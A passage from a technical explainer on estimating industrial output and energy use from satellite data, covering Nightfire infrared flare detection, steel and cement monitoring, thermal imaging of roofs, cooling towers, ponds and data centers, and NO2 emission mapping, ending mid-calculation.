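The flare's readings at 1.61 and 2.25 micrometres are well above the limit, and the ratio of the first to the second is 1.27. This ratio indicates the source's temperature regardless of its size, because size multiplies both readings equally. A source at 1,000 K would give a ratio of 0.42. Nightfire applies the same principle using all the available bands together.

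The temperature and brightness together give the flame's area. A pixel filled entirely with 1,800 K flame would have a brightness of about 77,000 at 1.61 micrometres. The measured brightness is 0.141, or 1.8 millionths of that, so the flame covers 1.8 millionths of the pixel's 550,000 square metres, which is about one square metre.

The Stefan–Boltzmann law then gives the radiant heat, meaning the power that the source sends out as radiation:

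5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 1,800⁴ × 1 square metre ≈ 595,000 watts, or 0.6 MW.

The flare releases more heat than this, since much of it leaves in the rising exhaust.

The published detection limit is a source of 0.26 square metres at 1,800 K, or about 0.15 MW of radiant heat, and 53 square metres at 700 K, or 0.7 MW. Elvidge and colleagues set the limit for each band at the radiance that 99.5% of a month's detections exceeded. To be detected on 19 out of 20 clear nights, a source would have to be about 1.4 times as strong as one at the four-standard-deviation threshold. At 1,800 K, that means 0.37 square metres, or 0.2 MW.

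The night-light band can detect a flame as small as 0.001 square metres at 1,800 K, but it can't distinguish flames from lamps. It also detects many small fires. In a part of central India chosen because such fires are common there, the band recorded 133,551 fire pixels in 2015 that Nightfire had missed, while Nightfire found 8,516.

Nightfire's temperature estimates did well in two tests, but one of the tests also showed that its power estimates can be far too high. A gas flare in Iraq should burn at a nearly constant temperature, and thirty readings in January 2013 averaged 1,720 K with a standard deviation of 61 K. For the searchlight on the Luxor hotel in Las Vegas, Nightfire estimated 6,000 K, which matches the rated colour temperature of the xenon lamps. However, its estimate of the searchlight's area, 0.2 square metres, would imply almost 15 MW of radiation, while the 39 lamps together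 draw only 0.27 MW. This is presumably because the lamps' reflectors aim the light straight up, while the calculation assumes a source that looks equally bright from every direction.

Very strong sources cause a different error by saturating one or two of the bands. In an example from 2019, removing the saturated readings lowered the estimated temperature from 1,151 to 988 K and more than doubled the estimated area, from 2,347 to 5,338 square metres. The radiant heat rose by only about a quarter because the lower temperature partly offset the larger area. Radiant heat is therefore safer to track over time than area.

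For years, the method also treated each pixel as a single hot source at one temperature, which is rarely true of a steelworks. *VIIRS Nightfire V4.0* describes how to fit two hot sources and a background. *VIIRS Nightfire Version 4.0 Now Operational* (Zhizhin, Elvidge and Bazilian, 2025) reports that the new version has run on all three VIIRS satellites since July 2025.

### The global catalog

Most of what Nightfire detects is burning vegetation. In *Global Satellite Monitoring of Exothermic Industrial Activity via Infrared Emissions*, Elvidge and colleagues (2023) identified industrial sites by looking for repeated detections in the same place, since factories don't move. They divided the world into cells roughly 460 metres across and calculated how often each had a detection on cloudless nights from 2012 to 2022. Cells with average temperatures below 1,300 K had to pass a detection-frequency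 threshold of 2%, and hotter ones, which are mostly flares, a threshold of 1%.

This left 14,939 clusters, some of which contained several sources. A single fixed source produces a characteristic patch of detections about 1.6 kilometres across, because the source falls in a different part of the pixel each night. The group split patches that were too large or had the wrong shape, which gave about 20,100 sites in 143 countries.

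Averaging over eleven years favours long-running sites. A furnace that started in the last year would have needed detections on roughly a fifth of that year's clear nights to reach 2% for the whole period. Once a site is in the catalog, its record is much more sensitive to change because it has an entry for every night since 2012.

Infrared readings alone do not identify an industry, so the group labelled most sites by matching them to existing lists of flares, steel mills, coal mines, cement works and landfills. Temperature helps to separate flares, which burn at 1,500 to 2,200 K, from nearly all other sites, but the cooler types overlap. The most common temperature was 1,084 K for metalworks, 1,074 K for wood processing and 1,215 K for landfills, some of which also burn off gas. Cement works, coal mines and volcanoes were below 1,000 K.

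Flares, which burn unwanted gas at oil and gas fields, made up 67% of the catalog. They are also the easiest sources to identify. In the 2013 paper, Elvidge and colleagues used sharper daytime images to check sites that averaged above 1,600 K and appeared on at least a fifth of clear nights, and 99% were flares. Classification is less reliable for industry in general. An earlier world map based on four years of Nightfire data listed 15,199 industrial heat sources, and *Combining Multi-Satellite Products for Monitoring the Steel Industry* (Faruolo, Hani and colleagues, 2026) reports that it was about 77% accurate.

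The nightly records show changes at single sites quite clearly. An offshore flare in Mexico burned strongly in 2014, 2016 and from 2019 to 2021. In late 2021 its brightness and temperature dropped, but a cooler source remained. The group concluded that flaring had stopped, perhaps because the operator had installed equipment to use the gas.

Large shocks stand out in national totals. The number of active sites in Yemen and their radiant heat both fell sharply in March 2015, when heavy bombing began. Libya's totals fell during its civil war and again between February and August 2020, during the pandemic. In the United States, the number of active sites rose from May 2017 to August 2019 as drilling for shale oil spread.

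But China's total also jumped at the end of 2017 because of changes in the satellite data rather than in the economy. The 2.25-micrometre band began recording at night that December, which let Nightfire measure many sources that had been too dim before. A second satellite started up in the same month and doubled the number of readings. Anyone using these totals as an index of output has to correct for such changes, as with night lights.

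### Testing infrared against steel output

Most steel begins in a blast furnace, which turns iron ore and coke into liquid iron, and a second furnace converts the iron into steel. This route leaves hot slag, open ladles and flames exposed in many places. TransitionZero's *Satellites and steel decarbonisation* (2024) maps the outlines of 2,301 furnaces, coke ovens and similar units at 345 plants, and estimates each plant's output from the hotspots above them. It uses Landsat 8 and the European satellite Sentinel-2. Sentinel-2's infrared pixels are 20 metres wide, narrow enough to separate one furnace from another and to detect hotspots in daylight.

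Faruolo and colleagues tested this kind of measurement on 1,246 Sentinel-2 images of two steelworks in Asturias, Spain, at Gijón and Avilés, taken from 2016 to 2024. They used three indices to compare brightness at 2.2, 1.6 and 0.8 micrometres in each image, and flagged pixels in which the longer wavelengths were unusually strong. They then compared the number of flagged pixels each year with Spain's reported steel production.

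R² was above 0.94 for both plants and all three indices, but these values may overstate the agreement between the indices and steel output. R² normally measures the share of variation around the average that a fitted line explains. However, the researchers forced the line through zero, and R² for such a line is usually measured from zero instead. If steel output and hot pixels each varied by 10% from year to year, with no connection between them, R² measured this way would still be about 0.98.

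The two figures also cover different plants. The satellite count leaves out twelve plants with electric furnaces, which made about 69% of Spain's steel in 2024. The researchers estimated production at Gijón and Avilés by dividing the national total between them in proportion to capacity, so the results for each plant are not an independent test.

Predicting a year not used in the fit is harder. Faruolo and colleagues fitted separate lines for Spain, France and Germany to data from 2016 to 2023, then used them to estimate output in 2024.

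| Country | Reported steel output, 2024 (million tonnes) | Errors of the three infrared estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | 12.0 | −8.8%, −6.1%, +5.7% |
| France | 10.8 | +0.1%, +3.1%, +14.6% |
| Germany | 37.2 | −15.1%, −14.5%, −12.6% |

Errors of 15% or less would be useful for a country that published no output figures. But steel output usually changes little from one year to the next. Using Spain's 2023 output of about 11.4 million tonnes as the estimate for 2024 would have given an error of about 5%, smaller than that of any of the three satellite estimates for Spain. The test needs to cover more years, especially ones with large changes in output, to show how much the images add.

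The study's better evidence concerns individual furnaces. The coke ovens at Gijón had been idle since 2013, and the images show almost no hot pixels there until they restarted in 2019. During the 2020 pandemic, hot pixels fell by about 50% at one of Gijón's blast furnaces and by 30% at the Avilés steel furnace. News reports at the time described the mills running at roughly half capacity in the worst months. The satellites tracked shutdowns and restarts well, but the evidence that they can measure a 5% change in output is weak.

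More tests of this kind would require production figures from individual plants, which companies rarely publish. TransitionZero says this is one reason it can't easily check its own estimates. The problem is widespread. Lancellotti, Malof and colleagues (2025), in *Closing Gaps in Emissions Monitoring with Climate TRACE*, reviewed 20 global emissions datasets and found that 15 are checked mainly against other datasets, which may share the same errors.

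Gas flares are an exception, because an operator can burn a known amount of gas while a satellite passes and use it to calibrate the satellite's estimates. Zhizhin, Elvidge and colleagues did this with single and double flares at low, medium and high flow in *An Improved Calibration for Satellite Estimation of Flared Gas Volumes* (2025). The amount of gas burned is still a poor guide to a refinery's output, because a refinery flares most when something has gone wrong, and a well-run one may flare very little at full production.

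### Cement and enclosed heat

Cement production is harder to track than steel production. *FusionNet* (2025) notes that ordinary images can locate a cement plant but are much less useful for telling whether it is running. A cement kiln is a long rotating steel tube that heats limestone and clay to about 1,450 °C, but a brick lining keeps the outside far cooler.

A kiln's shell at 300 °C would have to expose about 430 square metres to the satellite for Nightfire to detect it at 2.25 micrometres, but a kiln 60 metres long and 4 metres wide exposes only 240 square metres. The longer bands can still detect it, but the ground also radiates in those bands, which makes the kiln harder to distinguish. Roofs also hide many kilns from the satellite.

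A data scientist reported a similar problem with cement plants on an industry forum, in *tracking cement plant utilisation using satellite imagery technical questions*, where shortwave infrared readings of uncovered kilns did not match production indices. This is informal evidence from unfinished work, but it is consistent with the physics, because a kiln's shell temperature depends on the wear of its lining as well as on how much cement it makes.

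Satellite estimates of cement and steel production are already used to estimate daily CO2 emissions. *China daily CO2 emission estimates 2019-2025* (2026) takes monthly steel and cement production from official statistics and uses a commercial satellite service, the Kayrros Industrial Activity Monitor, to divide each month's total among its days. An error in the satellite data can therefore shift emissions between days but can't change the monthly total. The method assumes that the rest of industry, about a third of the sector's energy-related emissions, rises and falls with steel and cement. It also can't distinguish a change in output from a change in fuel or efficiency.

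Weather and season also interrupt the infrared record. Thick cloud hides even a large furnace, so India's count of active sites drops every monsoon. At high latitudes the summer sky never gets dark enough for detection, so Russia's totals dip from May to July even if industrial activity is steady. For flares, the group fills these summer gaps by assuming that activity did not change.

The largest omission from infrared detection is industry that runs on electricity. An electric arc furnace melts scrap at around 1,600 °C, but it has a lid and sits inside a building. TransitionZero limits its estimates to the blast-furnace route, which made 71% of the world's steel in 2023. The Tomago smelter makes aluminium at about 960 °C, but in covered cells indoors. Data center chips are much cooler, staying below 100 °C.

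Our imaginary 100 MW plant burns 20 MW of gas, but if the flame is inside a boiler, nothing hot enough for Nightfire to detect is exposed to the sky, and the plant would be missing from the record. A flare radiating only 0.6 MW in the open would appear on most clear nights.

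## Heat from warm buildings and cooling systems

Plants that run on electricity lose most of their energy as heat at temperatures far too low for Nightfire to detect. The heat leaves through roofs, fans, cooling towers and warm water, usually at less than 100 °C. Thermal sensors can record it, but the surroundings emit at the same wavelengths, so the contrast is poor. At 10 micrometres, a roof at 27 °C is only 18% brighter than ground at 17 °C.

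### Area times temperature

Because a sensor averages over each pixel, an object that covers a tenth of one and is 5 °C warmer than its surroundings raises the reading by about 0.5 °C. An object half as large with twice the temperature excess would give the same reading. Zhang and von Hippel express this as a condition for detecting a source smaller than a pixel:

A × (T − T_b) ≥ A_p × ΔT

Here A is the area of the source, T is its temperature and T_b is the temperature of the background. A_p is the area of ground in one pixel, and ΔT is the smallest temperature difference the sensor can detect. An ASTER pixel covers 8,100 square metres and the sensor can detect a difference of 0.2 °C, so the source's area multiplied by its temperature excess over the background must reach about 1,620 m²·°C. A surface of 162 square metres would have to be 10 °C warmer than the background to be detected, and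 one of 1,620 square metres only 1 °C warmer.

If a surface loses roughly 20 watts per square metre for each degree it is warmer than its surroundings, ASTER's limit corresponds to about 32 kW of heat. The table gives the same calculation for other sensors.

| Sensor | Pixel width (metres) | Temperature sensitivity (°C) | Smallest area × excess (m² × °C) | Heat leaving the surface (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
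| Landsat-5 | 120 | 0.5 to 1 | 7,200 to 14,400 | 140 to 290 |
| Landsat-7 | 60 | 0.5 to 1 | 1,800 to 3,600 | 36 to 72 |
| ASTER | 90 | 0.2 | 1,620 | 32 |
| Landsat 8 and 9 | 100 | 0.4 | 4,000 | 80 |
| ECOSTRESS | 70 | 0.3 | 1,470 | 29 |
| HotSat-1 | 3.5 | 2 | 25 | 0.5 |

The first three rows use Zhang and von Hippel's figures from 2000, and the two older Landsats have since retired. ECOSTRESS is a NASA thermal camera on the International Space Station. The sensitivities for ECOSTRESS and for Landsat 8 and 9 are design requirements, and the instruments are more sensitive than this in orbit. Landsat 8's noise is closer to 0.05 °C, which would lower its limit to about 10 kW.

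HotSat-1 could in theory detect a compact source about 65 times weaker than ASTER could, because its small pixels more than made up for its noise. According to ESA's *About HotSat-1*, the satellite recorded infrared at 3.7 to 5 micrometres by night. This is about half the wavelength that ASTER uses, so a mirror of a given size resolves finer detail. However, surfaces at everyday temperatures emit less at these shorter wavelengths. Ground at 27 °C is about 6.5 times as bright at 10 micrometres as at 4.5.

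Small pixels help less with a large, slightly warm roof. The roof of our imaginary 100 MW plant covers 50,000 square metres, or more than 4,000 HotSat-1 pixels. Averaging that many readings would reduce a random error of 2 °C to 0.03 °C, but errors that neighbouring pixels share would remain. Differences between roofs usually matter more than the choice of sensor when the roof is this large and only slightly warm.

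### Three roofs seen by Landsat-5

Zhang and von Hippel's condition accounts only for sensor noise, so images of real plants are a better guide to what an analyst can detect. Zhang and von Hippel discuss Landsat-5 thermal images of three enrichment plants.

| Plant | Power (MW) | Building area (m²) | Power per square metre (watts) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, United States | about 1,000 | 380,000 | 2,600 | roofs clearly visible in one image, fainter in another |
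| Lanzhou, China | 86 at full capacity | 36,000 | 2,400 | not visible, but perhaps not running |
| Almelo, Netherlands | 2.3 to 6.8 | 14,400 | 160 to 480 | no convincing signal |

Portsmouth typically drew less than half of its maximum power. Its three process buildings were each large enough to cover eight or nine Landsat-5 pixels, so some pixels contained only warm roof.

The Lanzhou plant used almost as much power per square metre, but its narrow process building filled only half of each pixel if it lay within one row of pixels, and a quarter if it straddled two. To appear equally warm, its roof therefore had to give off two to four times as much extra heat as a roof that filled the pixels. China had reportedly stopped making weapons uranium there in 1987, two years before the image was taken, but may still have been making reactor fuel. A sharper visible-light image from February 2000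 is easier to interpret. It shows no vapour above the plant's 16 cooling cells, from which Zhang and von Hippel conclude that the plant was not operating that day.

The paper gives a total of 100 to 500 kW for Almelo, which must be an error. The plant's capacity was 200,000 units of enrichment work a year, and each unit takes 100 to 300 kilowatt-hours, so it would average 2.3 to 6.8 MW. This agrees with the paper's own figure for power per square metre. The printed total fits the plant at Kahuta in Pakistan, which had less than a tenth of Almelo's capacity.

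The researchers who took the Almelo image in July 1992 thought that the plant might have been idle, but that its roof was more likely too cool to detect. A rough calculation supports them. If 4% of the power escaped through the roof, as at our imaginary plant, it would have warmed Almelo's roof by only 0.3 to 1.0 °C in a light wind, at or below what Landsat-5 could distinguish. The missing signal is therefore weak evidence that the plant was off. The same assumption gives a warming of about 5 °C for Portsmouth's roof and 1.2 to 2.4 °C for the Lanzhou pixel, which exceeds the sensor noise but is easy to lose among the surrounding buildings.

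An ordinary American office building uses about 70 watts per square metre, according to the same paper. Almelo used only two to seven times as much, so it would have been hard to distinguish from an ordinary heated building even with a perfect sensor.

### Cooling towers

In a wet cooling tower, warm water trickles down through rising air and partly evaporates. Warming a kilogram of dry air from 20 to 30 °C takes 10 kilojoules, and evaporating enough water to keep it saturated takes another 28. About three quarters of the heat therefore leaves in the vapour.

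Zhang and von Hippel estimate the effect for a group of large cooling towers in Siberia, each of which removed at least 200 MW of heat. At 20 °C and 50% humidity, the air leaving a tower would be about 14.5 °C warmer than the air around it. If the visible cloud covered only the mouth of the tower, about 700 square metres, the product of area and temperature excess would be around 10,000. This is well above the limits for Landsat-7 and ASTER, and within the range of uncertainty for Landsat-5. A warm roof losing only about 0.2 MW, roughly a thousandth of the tower's heat, would produce the same reading in the thermal image.

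Weather changes the size of the visible plume much more than the plant's power does. For one set of conditions with 80% humidity, the paper gives a calculated length of 50 metres in turbulent air and 500 metres in very stable air. At 50% humidity, the lengths fall to 20 and 200 metres. In dry desert air, the plume can be too short to see. A long plume is good evidence that a tower is running, but its length is a poor measure of the heat it carries.

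The Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, tested thermal detection at a 60 MW research reactor at Brookhaven National Laboratory, which used cooling towers. It compared a Landsat-5 image from a day when the reactor was running with one from a day when it was not, and found no convincing difference. This is better evidence than Lanzhou because the researchers knew whether the reactor was running in each image. However, the towers were much smaller than the Siberian ones, and Zhang and von Hippel expected ASTER to have a good chance of detecting them.

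### Ponds and warm rivers

Heat that goes into surface water is easier to measure because the water stays in view while it cools. A plant discharges warm water into one end of a cooling pond and takes cooler water back from the other. Each square metre of the surface loses heat in proportion to how far its temperature is above the equilibrium temperature, the temperature the pond would have with the plant switched off.

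The water therefore cools quickly near the outlet and more slowly as it approaches equilibrium. Adding up the losses from outlet to intake gives the pond area A needed for a heat flow P:

A / P = ln(r) / (K × (T_d − T_i)), with r = (T_d − T_e) / (T_i − T_e)

T_d is the temperature of the water discharged into the pond, T_i is the water temperature at the intake, and T_e is the equilibrium temperature. K is the heat lost per square metre for each degree above equilibrium, usually 20 to 40 watts. It depends on wind and temperature.

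Zhang and von Hippel apply the formula to Chernobyl, where four reactors could together give off 8 gigawatts (GW) of waste heat. They assume that water entered the pond at 35 °C and left it at 25 °C, with an equilibrium temperature of 20 °C and a K of 30. The ratio r is then 15 / 5 = 3, and its logarithm is about 1.1, so

A / P = 1.1 / (30 × 10) = 0.0037 square metres per watt,

or 3.7 square kilometres per gigawatt. Engineering handbooks give 2 to 8. For 8 GW, the formula requires about 29 square kilometres. The paper prints about 20, which is roughly the size of the pond in the Landsat image but does not follow from the values it assumes. A 20-square-kilometre pond could still have carried off 8 GW by running hotter, at an average of 13 °C above equilibrium instead of 9 °C.

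The power entering the pond is K times the pond's area times its average temperature excess, so a thermal image can be used to estimate the plant's heat output. An average excess of 13 °C over 20 square kilometres would imply an output of between 5 and 10 GW, with most of that range due to uncertainty in K. While the plant is running, the equilibrium temperature also has to be estimated from another source, such as a nearby lake of similar depth. Landsat-5 happened to image the Chernobyl pond on 22 April 1986, four days before the accident, and again on 8 May, after the reactors had stopped.

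The method requires measuring the whole warm area. An aircraft over the Savannah River site in South Carolina recorded streams of hot water about 4 kilometres long from two reactors of more than 2.5 GW each. The streams covered more than half a square kilometre and were at least 5 °C warmer than the river. Half a square kilometre of water that is 5 °C warmer than the river loses only 50 to 100 MW to the air, a percent or two of what the reactors produced. The rest of the heat either escaped to the air from much hotter water or flowed downstream.

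The smallest detectable heat flow depends on how far the water spreads. One ASTER pixel of water that is 0.2 °C too warm loses 32 to 65 kW. If a whole square kilometre is 0.2 °C too warm, the loss is

0.2 × 1,000,000 × 20 to 40 = 4 to 8 MW,

yet each pixel is still only at the edge of what the sensor can distinguish. Averaging the 123 pixels in that square kilometre would reduce random noise by a factor of 11. But natural differences in water temperature, from shallows, currents and shade, are often larger than 0.2 °C and do not average out in the same way.

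Our imaginary plant sends 91 MW into its cooling water. Under the assumptions used for Chernobyl, it would need a pond of about a third of a square kilometre, or some 40 ASTER pixels. The pond would average 9 °C above equilibrium, which would be obvious. To warm a lake by no more than 0.2 °C, the same heat would have to spread evenly over 11 to 23 square kilometres. Large rivers and seas dilute heat much more effectively than lakes because they keep bringing in cold water, and large flows of air do the same for heat from fans. The absence of a warm patch is therefore weak evidence about a plant beside a large body of moving water.

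A warm plume is also poor evidence of what a plant is making. In thermal images of Lake Kyzyltash, beside the Russian nuclear complex at Ozersk, the plume was up to 10 °C warmer than the lake in 1987 and up to 15 °C warmer in 1993. By 1993 Russia had reportedly shut down all five plutonium reactors there. Zhang and von Hippel presume that the heat came from reactors making tritium rather than plutonium.

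### Wind, roof material and sun

A roof's temperature depends on how quickly heat arrives from below and how quickly the air and sky remove it. Zhang and von Hippel use a standard engineering estimate in which the top surface loses 11.7 watts per square metre in still air for each degree it is warmer than its surroundings, plus another 3.8 for every metre per second of wind. A wind of 6 metres per second roughly triples the loss.

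If U is the heat that the roof lets through for each degree of difference across it, and C is the loss from the top, the excess at the surface is

(indoor temperature − outdoor temperature) × U / (U + C).

Ten centimetres of insulation gives a U of about 0.5. With such a roof, a hall 40 °C warmer than the outdoor air would warm the roof's surface by 1.6 °C in still air and 0.6 °C in the 6 m/s wind. Landsat-5 could detect differences of 0.5 to 1 °C, so the roof would stand out in still air but might not in the wind. Portsmouth's roofs could therefore fade from one image to the next while the plant kept running.

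Insulation causes a more serious problem for data centers. Suppose cooling keeps the air under the roof at 28 °C on a 10 °C night. In a light wind, an insulated roof will be about 0.4 °C warmer than the roof of an unheated building, whether the machines inside draw 10 MW or 100 MW, because the cooling system removes the additional heat. A warehouse kept at 28 °C would look the same. Under a thin metal roof that lets through ten times as much heat, the difference would be 3.6 °C, but it would still depend on the indoor temperature, not the power. For these buildings, the useful signal comes from the cooling equipment.

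Roof materials also differ in emissivity, the ratio of the radiation a surface emits to what an ideal black surface would emit at the same temperature. Most nonmetallic surfaces have an emissivity between 0.85 and 1. Near 27 °C, a 1.3% difference in emissivity between a roof and its surroundings makes their temperature readings differ by 1 °C, even if both are equally warm. Zhang and von Hippel suggest comparing readings from a calm day and a windy one, because wind reduces a real temperature difference but doesn't change the difference in emissivity.

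By day, sunlight produces much larger temperature differences. If the sun delivers 800 watts per square metre, a dark roof that absorbs 80% of it takes in 320 watts per square metre more than a pale roof that absorbs 40%. In a light wind, that makes the dark roof 16 °C warmer, four times the excess from the machines at our imaginary plant. Night images avoid direct solar heating, though concrete can stay warm for hours after sunset. The older Landsat images of Portsmouth were taken at about 9:45 in the morning, when the sun was already heating the roofs. ECOSTRESS passes over at different hours, and its data cover the whole cycle of day and night, according to *Land cover modulates the relationship between ECOSTRESS land surface temperature* (2026) from LCLUC, a NASA research programme on land use.

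Background variation raises the practical detection limit far above the values in the sensor table. Without earlier images of the same roof, the limit is 9 °C, and one ASTER pixel of roof has to lose about 1.5 MW through its surface to reach it. Earlier images lower the limit to 3.4 °C, which requires a loss of 0.55 MW. If sensor noise were the only constraint, 32 kW would be enough.

If 4% of a plant's power leaves through the roof, these limits correspond to about 4,600 watts of plant power per square metre without earlier images and 1,700 with them. Our imaginary plant, at 2,000, would be detectable only with earlier images, and Almelo would be undetectable either way. These thresholds are rough because the share that leaves through the roof varies widely, but they show that power per square metre can matter more than total power. A plant that spreads 100 MW over a very large floor may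 be harder to detect through its roof than a compact 20 MW plant.

### Thermal images of data centers

Cooling equipment is small and warm, so sensors with small pixels can detect it more easily. Suppose a chiller on a data center's roof removes 1 MW of heat, and its top surface covers 30 square metres and is 10 °C warmer than the roof. The area times the temperature difference is 300 m²·°C, about a fifth of the minimum ASTER can detect but 12 times the minimum for HotSat-1. The surface loses only about 6 kW. Nearly all the rest of the heat leaves in hot air, which these sensors can't record.

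In December 2025, SatVu, the British company behind the HotSat satellites, released a thermal image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas (SatVu, 2025). A bitcoin mine is a data center whose computers earn cryptocurrency by performing calculations. The image shows warm rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards, and the company says the image distinguishes the active parts of the site from the dormant ones. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* reports that the image came from HotSat-1, so it was about two years old when SatVu released it.

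SatVu did not name the mine, but *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* notes that Riot Platforms owns a mine in Rockdale that draws 700 MW. If that is the site in the image, it is an easy test, since it uses seven times as much power as our imaginary plant and its owner operates it openly. SatVu's announcement gives no temperatures and does not compare the image with electricity records. The announcement is good evidence that a satellite can distinguish running equipment from idle equipment, but it does not show how accurately anyone could estimate the site's power.

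To make an estimate, an analyst would need to relate the temperature of the chillers to the heat they remove, which changes with the weather, fan speed and equipment design. Transformers may be more useful because they warm up as they carry more current, although wind also cools them. With a few weeks of electricity readings from one site, an analyst could calibrate that site's images and then follow later changes. Applying the same calibration to another site would be much less reliable.

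HotSat-1 failed in December 2023, six months after its launch, and SatVu had no replacement in orbit until it launched HotSat-2 on 30 March 2026. HotSat-2 began commercial work in June, according to SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026). In December SatVu released the first images from a third satellite, according to SatNews' *SatVu Releases HotSat-3 First Light Images as Thermal Demand Rises* (2026). SatVu's *Imaging specifications* describes a planned group of eight satellites that could return to the same target 10 to 20 times a day. The stated pixel width and sensitivity are the same as HotSat-1's.

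The first HotSat-2 images covered three energy sites. SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) reports that the satellite recorded activity at the Hermanos Díaz refinery in Cuba on 25 April, two days before the government announced its first products from domestic crude oil. SatVu did not release the image until 7 May, so this was not a public prediction, but it suggests that thermal images can reveal a restart before officials do. The company also describes a gas plant in Western Australia as running at 50% of capacity, but does not explain how it calculated that figure, which is much harder to determine than whether a site is on or off.

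These satellites also cover little ground each day. ESA lists a capacity of 200 scenes a day for HotSat-1, each about 3.5 by 4.5 kilometres, for a total of about 3,150 square kilometres. At that rate, even without clouds, one satellite would take about 130 years to photograph all the world's land once, and eight would take about 16 years.

### Warming around data centers

Other researchers have looked for data centers' heat in coarser images that cover the whole world. *The data heat island effect*, a 2026 preprint from a team led by Andrea Marinoni of the University of Cambridge, reported that the land surface warmed by an average of 2 °C after a data center opened, and by up to 9 °C in some places. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers calculated that the warming extended about 10 km from the sites and affected as many as 343 million people. If waste heat were the cause, even modest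 data centers would be easy to detect from space.

The data make that explanation unlikely. Judge (2026), in *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect*, describes the sample as 8,472 data centers built outside cities between 2004 and 2024. Most were around 10 to 20 MW. The temperature data had pixels 500 metres wide, so each reading mixed the data center with roads, car parks and fields. Judge, an analyst at the data-center research body Uptime Institute, argues that concrete roofs and car parks alone could account for the warming.

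The blogger Andy Masley makes the same argument with a calculation. He supposes that a 100 MW data center, far larger than most in the study, puts all its heat into the ground within 1.6 kilometres, which is about 12.5 watts per square metre. The study reports warming of about 1.5 °C over this distance, which would require at least 15 watts per square metre. Masley thinks only 2 to 5% of the heat would really reach the ground there, enough to warm it by 0.02 to 0.05 °C. A 15 MW site would cause less than 0.2 °C of warming even in the impossible case that all its heat stayed nearby.

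New buildings and paving explain the size of the warming more easily. On a sunny day, Masley estimates, they are 20 to 35 °C warmer than grass. A 500-metre pixel covers 250,000 square metres. Replacing 25,000 square metres of grass in it with surfaces 20 °C warmer raises the average by

25,000 × 20 / 250,000 = 2 °C.

The area-temperature rule also applies here, with sunlight as the source of the excess. The surrounding land may not have warmed at all. The result also does not show that people nearby experienced hotter air, because satellites measure surface temperature, a distinction that LCLUC also stresses.

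The jump in temperature at about the time each data center opened remains unexplained, since construction should warm the site more gradually. Masley first suggested that builders add roofs and car parks near the end, but withdrew the part about roofs after people with more knowledge of construction objected. The opening dates in the database may also be imprecise. Waste heat does not explain a sudden jump well either, since operators usually fill a data center with computers over months or years. Comparing the sites with warehouses of similar size, built at the same time, would help to separate the effects of construction and waste heat.

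The same problem affects any attempt to find new plants by looking for warming in coarse images. If our hypothetical plant replaced a field and its whole roof lay within one 500-metre pixel, the roof alone could raise the daytime reading by 4 °C, while running the plant would add only 0.8 °C.

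## Nitrogen dioxide from burning fuel

Burning fuel releases nitrogen dioxide (NO2), which helps distinguish factories from other warm surfaces. Dark roofs and car parks warm up much as a factory does, but they don't emit the gas. NO2 drifts for kilometres beyond the stack, so even a satellite with pixels several kilometres wide can measure it. But the amount of NO2 depends on how a plant burns its fuel and cleans its exhaust, as well as on how much fuel it burns.

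### From flame to column density

Nitrogen and oxygen, the two main gases in air, do not react at everyday temperatures. In a flame above roughly 1,500 °C, some of the oxygen splits into single atoms, which react with nitrogen molecules to form nitric oxide (NO). The reaction speeds up steeply as the flame gets hotter, so two burners using the same fuel gas can produce very different amounts of NO. Burning coal and oil produces additional NO because these fuels contain nitrogen.

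Power plants emit most of their NOx as NO, which absorbs little visible light. As the plume mixes with the surrounding air, ozone converts the NO to NO2, while sunlight splits some of the NO2 apart again. When the two processes balance, the ratio of all NOx to NO2 is

NOx / NO2 = 1 + J / (k × [O3])

J is the fraction of NO2 molecules that sunlight splits each second, k is the rate constant for the reaction of NO with ozone, and [O3] is the ozone concentration. With the sun 30° from the vertical, air at 20 °C and 50 parts per billion of ozone, J is 0.0086 per second and k × [O3] is 0.022 per second. The ratio of NOx to NO2 is then about 1.4, so an instrument that measures only NO2 misses almost 30% of the NOx.

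NO2 absorbs mainly violet and blue light. Varon, Jervis and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Quantifying NOx point sources with Landsat and Sentinel-2 satellite observations* that it absorbs 47 times as strongly in the Landsat 8 satellite's bluest band as in its red band. TROPOMI, a European instrument launched in 2017, splits reflected sunlight into much narrower bands. This reveals NO2's distinctive absorption pattern, and its depth gives the amount of gas along the light's slanted path down to the ground and back up.

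Software then subtracts the NO2 in the stratosphere and divides the rest by an air mass factor, which converts the slanted path to a vertical one. With the sun 45° from the vertical and the satellite overhead, this factor would be 2.4 based on geometry alone. For NO2 near the ground, the factor is usually lower, because air scatters some of the light back to the satellite before it reaches the plume.

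The result is a column density, the amount of gas above a unit area of ground. Around Memphis, Tennessee, it is about 2 × 10¹⁵ molecules per square centimetre, or 1.5 milligrams of NO2 above each square metre. TROPOMI maps the globe daily at about 13:30 local time, with pixels as small as 3.5 by 5.5 kilometres.

In daylight NOx soon reacts to form nitric acid. *Evaluating Sentinel-5P TROPOMI tropospheric NO2 column densities with airborne and Pandora spectrometers* gives its lifetime as a few hours, and lists lightning and soils as natural sources. Beirle, Borger and colleagues (2023), in *Improved catalog of NOx point source emissions (version 2)*, use a formula that gives a lifetime of 2.3 hours at a latitude of 25° and 4.3 hours at 50°. In a wind of 5 metres per second, a plume would therefore lose nearly two thirds of its NOx within 42 kilometres at 25° and 77 kilometres at 50°. Because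 the gas decays so quickly, high columns occur only near places that are still emitting, which makes it useful for locating sources.

### Wind times gradient

Averaging column maps over many days reduces noise, but it also smears each plume around its source because the wind changes direction. In *Pinpointing Nitrogen Oxide Emissions from Space* (2019), Beirle's group at the Max Planck Institute for Chemistry avoided most of this smearing by combining each map with that day's wind before averaging.

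Air that passes over a stack carries more NOx when it leaves than when it arrived, and the stack must have added the difference. In the 2023 version of the method, the quantity to average is

A = w · ∇V

In the equation A = w · ∇V, V is the column density of NOx, w is the wind, and ∇V is the gradient of V, its change per metre across the map. The dot product keeps only the change along the wind. Uniform background pollution has no gradient, so it adds nothing to A, however high it is. Adding up A over a circle 15 kilometres in radius gives the total emission inside it, before corrections.

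Suppose that a wind of 5 metres per second blows through a corridor 10 kilometres wide, and that the NO2 column rises from 2.0 to 2.6 milligrams per square metre as the air passes a plant. The plant has apparently added

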